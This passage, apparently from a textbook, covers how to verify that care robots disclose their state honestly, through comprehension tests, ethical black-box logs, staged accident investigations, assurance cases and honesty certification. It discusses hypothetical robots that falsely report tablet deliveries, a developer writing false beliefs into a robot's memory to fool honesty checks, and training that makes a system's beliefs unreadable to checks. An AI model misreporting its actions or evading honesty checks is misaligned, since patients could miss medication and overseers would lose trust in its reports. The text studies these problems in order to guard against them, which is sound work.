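A maker could require that, before the robot goes on sale, a stated share of the people who will meet it can work out the four facts from its signals. The test would take place in a furnished flat, where participants read, make tea and talk to a visitor so that the signals have to compete for their attention. Testers would stage each fact in contrasting states, in random order:

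| Fact | What testers stage | What they ask | What they watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Software speaks, or an operator speaks | "Who or what were you just talking to?" | He takes the software's small talk for a nurse's advice |
| Camera | It is recording, or it has no power | "Is the robot taking pictures in here?" | He leaves a private letter in view while it records |
| Remote operator | Someone watches silently, or nobody has access | "Can anyone outside this flat see or hear you?" | He calls to an operator who has disconnected |
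| Delivery | The box is on the table or the floor, or the robot can't tell | "Where are your tablets?" | He asks for a second dose without looking |

The contrasting states are essential. A suspicious participant who always says that somebody is watching would be right whenever an operator had access, even if he never noticed the lights. Testers should therefore count him as understanding the signal only if he is right in both states. Someone who guesses at random on a yes-or-no question would pass one time in four. With two trials of each state, that falls to one in sixteen:

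$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

Asking a question can prompt people to look for the answer. Someone asked about a camera, for example, will start looking for an indicator lamp. Testers should therefore observe behaviour before asking any questions, and vary which fact they ask about first. They can then compare people's first answers with their later ones.

After a wrong answer, the tester asks "Did you notice anything change?" and then "What do you think the orange lights mean?" If the participant noticed nothing, the signal needs to be louder or better placed. If he noticed the lights but misread them, the maker needs a different symbol or sentence. If he answers every question correctly but still behaves as if nobody could see him, the robot's manner may be influencing him more than the disclosure. The maker can check this by testing another group with the same robot,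 but with a plainer face and voice.

A control group should meet the robot with its signals turned off. If these participants answer as well as the others, they must be relying on something else, such as the hum of the motors or guesswork. Because this involves misleading people, the maker would need approval from an ethics committee and participants' consent to an experiment that withholds some information, and would have to give them a full explanation afterwards. The testers should use a colleague as the operator and delete the recordings.

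Suppose the maker wants 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of a group understands a signal. If everyone in the sample passes, the required number of people is the smallest n for which

$$0.9^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 29$$

A test that permits one failure needs at least 46 people, and a test that permits two needs at least 61. The maker has to choose the sample size and the permitted number of failures before starting, because adding people until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation. Asking one person 29 questions is not a substitute for testing 29 people. The maker also needs separate samples of patients without dementia, patients with dementia, and visitors.

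The 90 per cent threshold is a choice, and it would allow up to one person in ten to be unaware that a stranger was watching. For the operator signal, a maker might require 95 per cent, which means testing 59 people with no failures. The maker should also repeat the test after participants have lived with the robot for a month, when the signals are no longer new.

Some patients with dementia will fail the test however clear the signals are. Lowering the pass mark for them would make the result look better without protecting anyone. The maker needs safeguards for these patients that don't depend on their understanding. The gateway could block an operator until a carer in the home agrees, the colour camera could stay unpowered while the patient is dressing, and every delivery report could go to the carer as well.

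## Records of operation and the overall case for approval

Suppose the care robot passes its comprehension test and goes on sale. Six months later a patient misses three days of heart tablets. He says the robot told him each morning that they were on the table, and the maker insists that its robots report failures. Nobody else was in the room, so only a record made at the time could settle who is right.

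### A flight recorder for robots

Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958, and modern recorders log more than 1,000 quantities. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) propose an equivalent for robots that deal directly with people. The ethical black box is a device or program that securely records what a robot sensed, decided and did, with the date and time of each entry. They chose the name because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy such a robot without one. They published the technical details as draft 0.1 of an open standard and invited comments.

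One record in the box identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person to contact. Another gives the number of entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. All the others hold data about the robot's operation, in labelled fields:

| Field | Contents | Default timing |
|---|---|---|
| actD, actV | The position the software demanded from a motor, and the position it reached | Every 2 seconds |
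| irSe, tchS | Readings from infrared and touch sensors | Every 2 seconds |
| camF | A still picture from a camera | Every 10 seconds, or less often |
| txtC, txtR | A command to the robot and its reply, as text | When they happen |
| decC | A decision, as a code number, with an optional reason in words | None given |
| sysX | Anything the manufacturer wants to add | None given |

When the memory is full, the box overwrites the oldest operating data. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect what the robot does. As the researchers acknowledge, this also means the robot can't read the box to answer questions like "Why did you just do that?", which is one use they hope for. A maker could keep a second copy of the data for the robot to use in explanations.

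Each record ends with a checksum, a short number computed from the record's contents. If a faulty memory chip changes the record, the number no longer matches. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so anyone who alters a record can easily compute a new one. The draft also calls for a 64-bit checksum but leaves room for only 32 bits. A stronger design would compute a cryptographic checksum from each record together with the previous checksum, and send the latest one to the care company every night. If the maker later rewrote Tuesday's entries, the new checksums would not match the one the care company already holds.

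### Comparing the robot's words with its memory

Almost all the operating fields are optional, so a maker could follow the draft and record little more than the battery level. The draft also has no field for what the decision layer believes. The care robot's maker could use a sysX field for this, adding an entry whenever one of the four facts changes in the robot's memory. A disputed delivery might then look like this:

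| Time | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 08:04:10 | actV | Gripper open |
| 08:04:12 | sysX | Box on table: true (source: vision) |
| 08:04:13 | decC | 0042: report success, because box on table |
| 08:04:15 | txtR | "Your tablets are on the table." |
| 08:04:16 | camF | Picture of the table, with no box on it |

The robot's sentence matches its memory, so the report was honest. The picture contradicts both, so the report was false and the investigator should examine the vision software. If the sysX entry had read "false", the robot would have contradicted its own memory, and the investigator would look for a fault in the decision layer or the speech software.

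Records taken at the default intervals could miss important events. A camera that takes a picture every ten seconds may take one just before the gripper opens and the next after a visitor has picked up the box. DR3 requires the ear lights to turn orange within one second, which can't be checked from readings two seconds apart. The maker should therefore log every statement, light change and operator connection as it happens, and take a picture with every delivery report. The log should include both the command sent to the lights and the measured current, because the software may command an orange light that never comes on.

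In their 2020 paper on accident investigation, Winfield and colleagues also recommend storing both the audio of a spoken command and the speech recogniser's transcript of it. If a patient asks "Are you a person?" and the robot talks about the weather, investigators can compare the two to see whether it misheard the question.

### A fictional fall and a staged one

The same 2020 paper describes an imaginary accident with a robot much like the care robot. Rose, who lives alone, slips off a chair in her kitchen. Her robot doesn't raise the alarm, and a neighbour finds her on the floor. Investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, a paramedic and others, then read the robot's log for the previous 24 hours. The robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home. Its sensors were producing faulty data, almost certainly because a cleaner kept wiping them with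 disinfectant. The log has no entry for the fall, but it shows that the robot had asked aloud several times for help with its connection.

The robot truthfully disclosed its fault to someone who probably didn't understand it. The investigators recommend that it send such alerts to a maintenance engineer instead, which shows why a disclosure requirement has to name the right recipient.

To identify causes, they ask of each factor whether the outcome would have been different without it. Rose had forgotten to wear her alarm bracelet, but the bracelet also depended on the hub, so wearing it wouldn't have helped. Winfield and colleagues invented the accident and its log, so the story only illustrates their method. To test it, they planned mock accidents with real robots and human volunteers.

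*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the series, staged in Bristol in February 2024. The exoskeleton is a powered frame worn on the arms to help with lifting. Volunteers played Paul, a warehouse worker who wears it; Mike, his supervisor; a second supervisor; a senior manager; a paramedic; and the manufacturer's representative. Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole story beforehand. The others improvised as the events happened, so they had real memories to report. Two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved.

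In the story, Paul and Mike argue and Mike falls. Paul carries on alone, against advice, and a box drops on his face. The black box logged 12 values every second. Six came from muscle-activity sensors and the movement decisions based on them, and the other six were the position, torque and temperature of the two elbow joints.

| Question | Witnesses | Log | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike said he did, Paul denied it | No arm movement at the time, but the muscle data was missing | Perhaps not, with low confidence |
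| Why did the box fall on Paul? | Paul said the exoskeleton stopped responding; the manager thought Paul was upset and had moved wrongly | Every value dropped to zero | The power failed, with high confidence |

The log settled the second dispute correctly, because the organisers had planned the power cut. But the investigators later pointed out that a row of zeros could also mean the recorder had failed. They recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry that shows only that the robot is powered up and working. The missing muscle data was an unplanned fault, and it left unresolved the one question on which the two men directly contradicted each other.

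The investigators had no exoskeleton expert on their team and found the data hard to interpret. They wished they had read the log before the interviews so they could have asked better questions, but they also worried that a log can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened.

One staged event can't show how often logs settle disputes. The exercise also didn't test whether investigators could detect a false report, because an exoskeleton makes no statements. The care robot's maker could test this cheaply by hiding the pill box, letting the robot announce a delivery, and asking investigators who weren't there to work out what happened.

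### Recorders in cars

According to the 2020 paper by Winfield and colleagues, an aircraft recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's event data recorder may keep only 30 seconds. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can stay in a lane without the driver's constant control, requires a different kind of recorder, mainly to show whether the person or the system was driving. It logs the date and time whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, gives way to the driver's steering or braking, or starts an emergency manoeuvre.

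The regulation requires much less data than the ethical black box could hold, but it covers who is in control, which the draft standard has no field for. The care robot's maker could copy the idea by logging when an operator gets permission, connects, receives the first image, takes over the arm and disconnects. These entries need no pictures, so they intrude little on the patient's privacy. A car's request for the driver to take over is itself a disclosure. The recorder shows that the car made the request, but not whether the driver noticed it.

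People also use recorders for different purposes. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues report in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) that most carmakers use a tamper-protected "trip recorder", whose data can help to assign liability after an accident. Aviation keeps safety investigations separate from blame so that staff can speak openly. A care company that used the log mainly to discipline its remote operators would probably hear less from them about near misses.

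### What a log leaves out

A log contains only what the robot recorded, including its mistakes. If hand cream smears the lens, the picture in the log will be smeared too, and the investigator may be no more able than the robot was to tell whether a box was there. A second source of evidence, such as the switch under the bedside tray, helps the investigator as much as it helps the robot during the delivery.

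If a vision-language-action model drives the robot, investigators can compare the robot's statements with the pictures to judge whether they were true, but the log will contain no readable record of the model's beliefs for judging whether the statements were honest. The reason field would help little if the model wrote the reasons itself, since that text may not have influenced the action.

A more complete log intrudes more on the patient. Storing a picture every ten seconds would produce 8,640 pictures of the patient's home each day. DR2 counts storing an image as recording, so the lamp beside the lens would stay on constantly. Winfield and Winkle's assessment of the imaginary teddy bear has the same conflict, since it recommends both deleting personal data immediately and building in a secure data logger.

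Recording only around events eases the conflict. With four deliveries and two pictures for each, the robot stores eight pictures a day instead of 8,640, and it can crop them to the tabletop. It could keep the text entries for several months and the pictures for a week or two, because a missed dose may go unnoticed for days. But an investigator will have no picture of anything unexpected that happens between deliveries, such as a fall in the hallway.

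### A case for the delivery report

The log is useful after something has gone wrong. Before the robot goes on sale, its maker has to get it approved, using proofs, tests and experiments that each cover a different part of the robot. An assurance case organises this material. *Assurance 2.0* is one method for writing such cases, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes its parts. A claim asserts a property of something, as in "The train is safe". Evidence establishes facts that bear on the claim. An argument connects the claim to what is known or assumed, and side claims add assumptions and further justification. Chance and colleagues describe published guidance on assuring machine-learning components (AMLAS) and on writing safety cases for fully automated vehicles (UL 4600).

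The care robot's maker wants to claim that the robot never reports a delivery that did not happen. No finite number of tests can show this, so the maker narrows the claim: "In furnished flats with good lighting, software version 4.1 reports fewer than 1 in 100 failed deliveries as successful."

The maker needs a second claim so that the robot can't pass by staying silent. For example, the maker could claim that the robot reports success after at least 95% of successful deliveries. Fisher and colleagues describe a similar problem in air traffic control, where a system could keep aircraft apart by grounding them all. They therefore want regulators to specify how much traffic the system must handle.

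The case for the first claim could look like this:

| Step | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Every report of success goes through the checker | Inspection and fault injection | Nobody later adds another route to the loudspeaker |
| Release | The checker releases a report only when its evidence shows the box on the table | Model checking | The robot runs the program that the engineers checked |
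| Vision | After fewer than 1 in 100 failed deliveries, the evidence wrongly shows the box on the table | Tests with at least 300 varied failures | Customers' homes resemble the test flats |
| Understanding | People don't mistake any other sentence or gesture for a report of success | Experiments with patients and visitors | The participants resemble the people who will meet the robot |
| Operation | The rate stays below 1 in 100 after the sale | Black-box records, compared with what carers find on the table | The records are intact and somebody reads them |

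The evidence for the last step doesn't exist before the sale, so the first approval has to rely on the other four steps and a plan for collecting the records.

Vision is the weakest step, because testers can only sample the tissues, smears and evening shadows that will appear in front of the camera. The maker should spend any extra money on more test flats or a tray switch rather than a second proof about the checker. The tray switch would add evidence from a different method, and Chance and colleagues describe combining consistent evidence from different methods as a way to increase confidence.

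Confidence also shrinks as steps accumulate. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the first four steps. In the worst case the doubts add up, and the assessor can be sure only that confidence in all four together is at least

$$1 - 4 \times 0.05 = 80\%$$

### Two frameworks for certification

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system's behaviour into three layers, each suited to different methods of verification:

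- *Reactions* are fast, low-level responses, such as stopping the arm when it touches a hand. Engineers can test these and analyse mathematical models of the control system.
- *Rules* say what to do in normal situations, such as reporting a failed delivery within ten seconds. Model checking works well here.
- *Principles* guide the system when no rule fits or when it may be right to break one. Researchers have used model checking here too, on programs with explicit goals and beliefs.

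Fisher and colleagues suggest working out what to verify by looking at how society licenses people who do the same job. The developer asks what the licence tests, what everyone takes for granted about the person, which laws apply, and what the equipment's designers assumed about its user. The second question matters most for honest disclosure. A home carer may have to show that she can read a prescription label, but nobody tests whether she would claim to have delivered tablets she had dropped, because employers assume she wouldn't. With a robot, somebody has to write that assumption down as a requirement and check that the robot meets it.

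They also argue that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted. A car may speed because it has the wrong speed limit in memory, or because it judges that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. Similarly, a robot may falsely report a delivery because it has a wrong belief, or because it is following a rule to reassure the patient.

The framework is a roadmap with illustrative examples, and its creators have not shown that a regulator could use it. They also identify a problem it doesn't solve. Existing approval methods tend to assume that developers can list all hazards in advance and that the list won't change during the system's life. A robot that keeps learning in the patient's home violates this assumption.

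*ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance), a proposal from September 2026, focuses on such changes. It is unrelated to the study of attention with the same name. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the company behind it, Wybe Labs, also created two of the three schemes it recommends. Under the proposal, developers first test the AI model against a safety benchmark. An independent body then assesses the complete robot on eight abilities, one of which includes matching its stated reasons to its behaviour. Finally, the operator of a site authorises a particular robot to do one kind of task there. Permission to carry meals in a care home would not extend to a private flat, and evidence from the care home would not count towards permission for the flat.

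Each permission starts as provisional. In Wybe Labs' example, a care-home robot earns full status after at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, correct use of its fallback procedure at least 98 per cent of the time, and no unresolved serious incident. If the robot later fails to meet its conditions, its permission is suspended and its autonomy drops one level, both automatically.

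The company says that experiments have not validated these numbers, and 400 hours is too short to establish the intervention rate. The limit permits one intervention in that time. If interventions occur independently, one in 400 hours is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as

$$\frac{4.74}{400} \approx 1.2 \text{ per 100 hours}$$

This is almost five times the limit. Even a robot that needed no interventions would have to run for about 1,200 hours to show that its rate was below 0.25. The measure also excludes false reports that nobody notices. A supervisor who hears "Your tablets are on the table" and doesn't look has no reason to intervene, so the care robot would need a separate count of false reports among its failed deliveries.

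### Certifying only robots built for honesty

Evans and colleagues suggest an "honesty certification" only for kinds of AI system whose honesty is easier to check, since we can't expect to be able to check every system. The certification could also require developers to have followed good practice. A system's beliefs can become unreadable even if its developer isn't trying to hide anything. If the system earns more reward in training when it can lie freely, training may favour internal workings that honesty checks can't interpret.

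A care robot with a separate decision layer, fixed sentences for deliveries and a log of its memory is a good candidate for a certificate of honest disclosure. An assessor can look up what the robot believes, check the proof that it doesn't contradict its beliefs, and use the log to compare what it said with what it believed. A robot driven by a single network could not get this certificate, but it could get one for true delivery reports if a separate checker controlled them.

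Evans and colleagues don't want honesty certification to be used on its own, partly because a developer could deliberately exploit strategic delusion. For example, an update could write "camera off" into the care robot's memory during certain recordings.

They would rather start with a standard against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that a present-day AI system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. A robot that announces a delivery without looking at the table violates this standard if the box often misses the table, whatever the robot's memory contains. They also propose separate bodies to certify systems and to judge challenged statements. The certifier would rely mainly on the assurance case. The black box would matter more to the body deciding whether the robot really told the patient that his heart tablets were on the table.

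### When the maker argues its own case

The maker writes the assurance case, chooses the evidence and profits from approval, so the argument may be one-sided even if every sentence in it is true. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) warns that authors tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, and that this has contributed to severe accidents. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as an example.

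Practitioners' main answer is to write the doubts into the case. They call a recorded doubt a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes doubts about a claim, about its evidence, and about the inference from one to the other. The vision step could face all of them:

| Type | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | In a trial flat, the software often reported a folded tissue as the box |
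| Undermining | The evidence | The observer could hear the robot's report, which may have influenced the verdict |
| Undercutting | The inference | The 300 failures came from only 30 room arrangements, so they are not independent |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a strict rule for such doubts. A claim affected by a doubt counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, until the team refutes the doubt or accepts it as residual. A single unresolved doubt about the room arrangements would therefore delay approval of the whole robot.

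A maker can still cheat by recording weak doubts and refuting them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why the team raised or dismissed each doubt, what it assumed and how serious the consequences could be. A card for the smeared lens might read: "Dismissed, because the robot checks the printed pattern on its gripper before each picture. Assumes that any smear over the table also covers the pattern." A reviewer can test that assumption in a minute by smearing hand cream on the lens.

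That reviewer should not work for the maker. An independent reviewer with access to the robot and its logs is more likely to raise doubts the team would rather avoid, particularly if the maker can't replace a strict reviewer with a lenient one. Researchers are also studying whether language models can suggest missing doubts. The models might widen the search, but someone still has to decide which suggestions matter. Practitioners disagree about how much confidence a claim deserves once the team has resolved every recorded doubt, since the list may be incomplete.

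Finally, approval has to lapse when the robot changes. An assurance case written in steps shows what the maker has to repeat. New vision software requires tests on another 300 failures, but the proof about the checker still holds if the checker's code is the same. A new voice may require another experiment with patients but no new deliveries. In a robot run by a single network, any update could affect everything, so the maker would have to repeat nearly all the tests.

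*ARC* allows more autonomy to robots whose software changes only through tested releases than to those that learn on site. Fisher and colleagues point out that checking newly learned behaviour requires either taking the robot out of service or finding a method fast enough to use while it runs. If the care robot receives an update that has not yet been approved, a simpler option is to keep delivering the tablets but, instead of reporting success, ask the patient or a carer to check the table each time.
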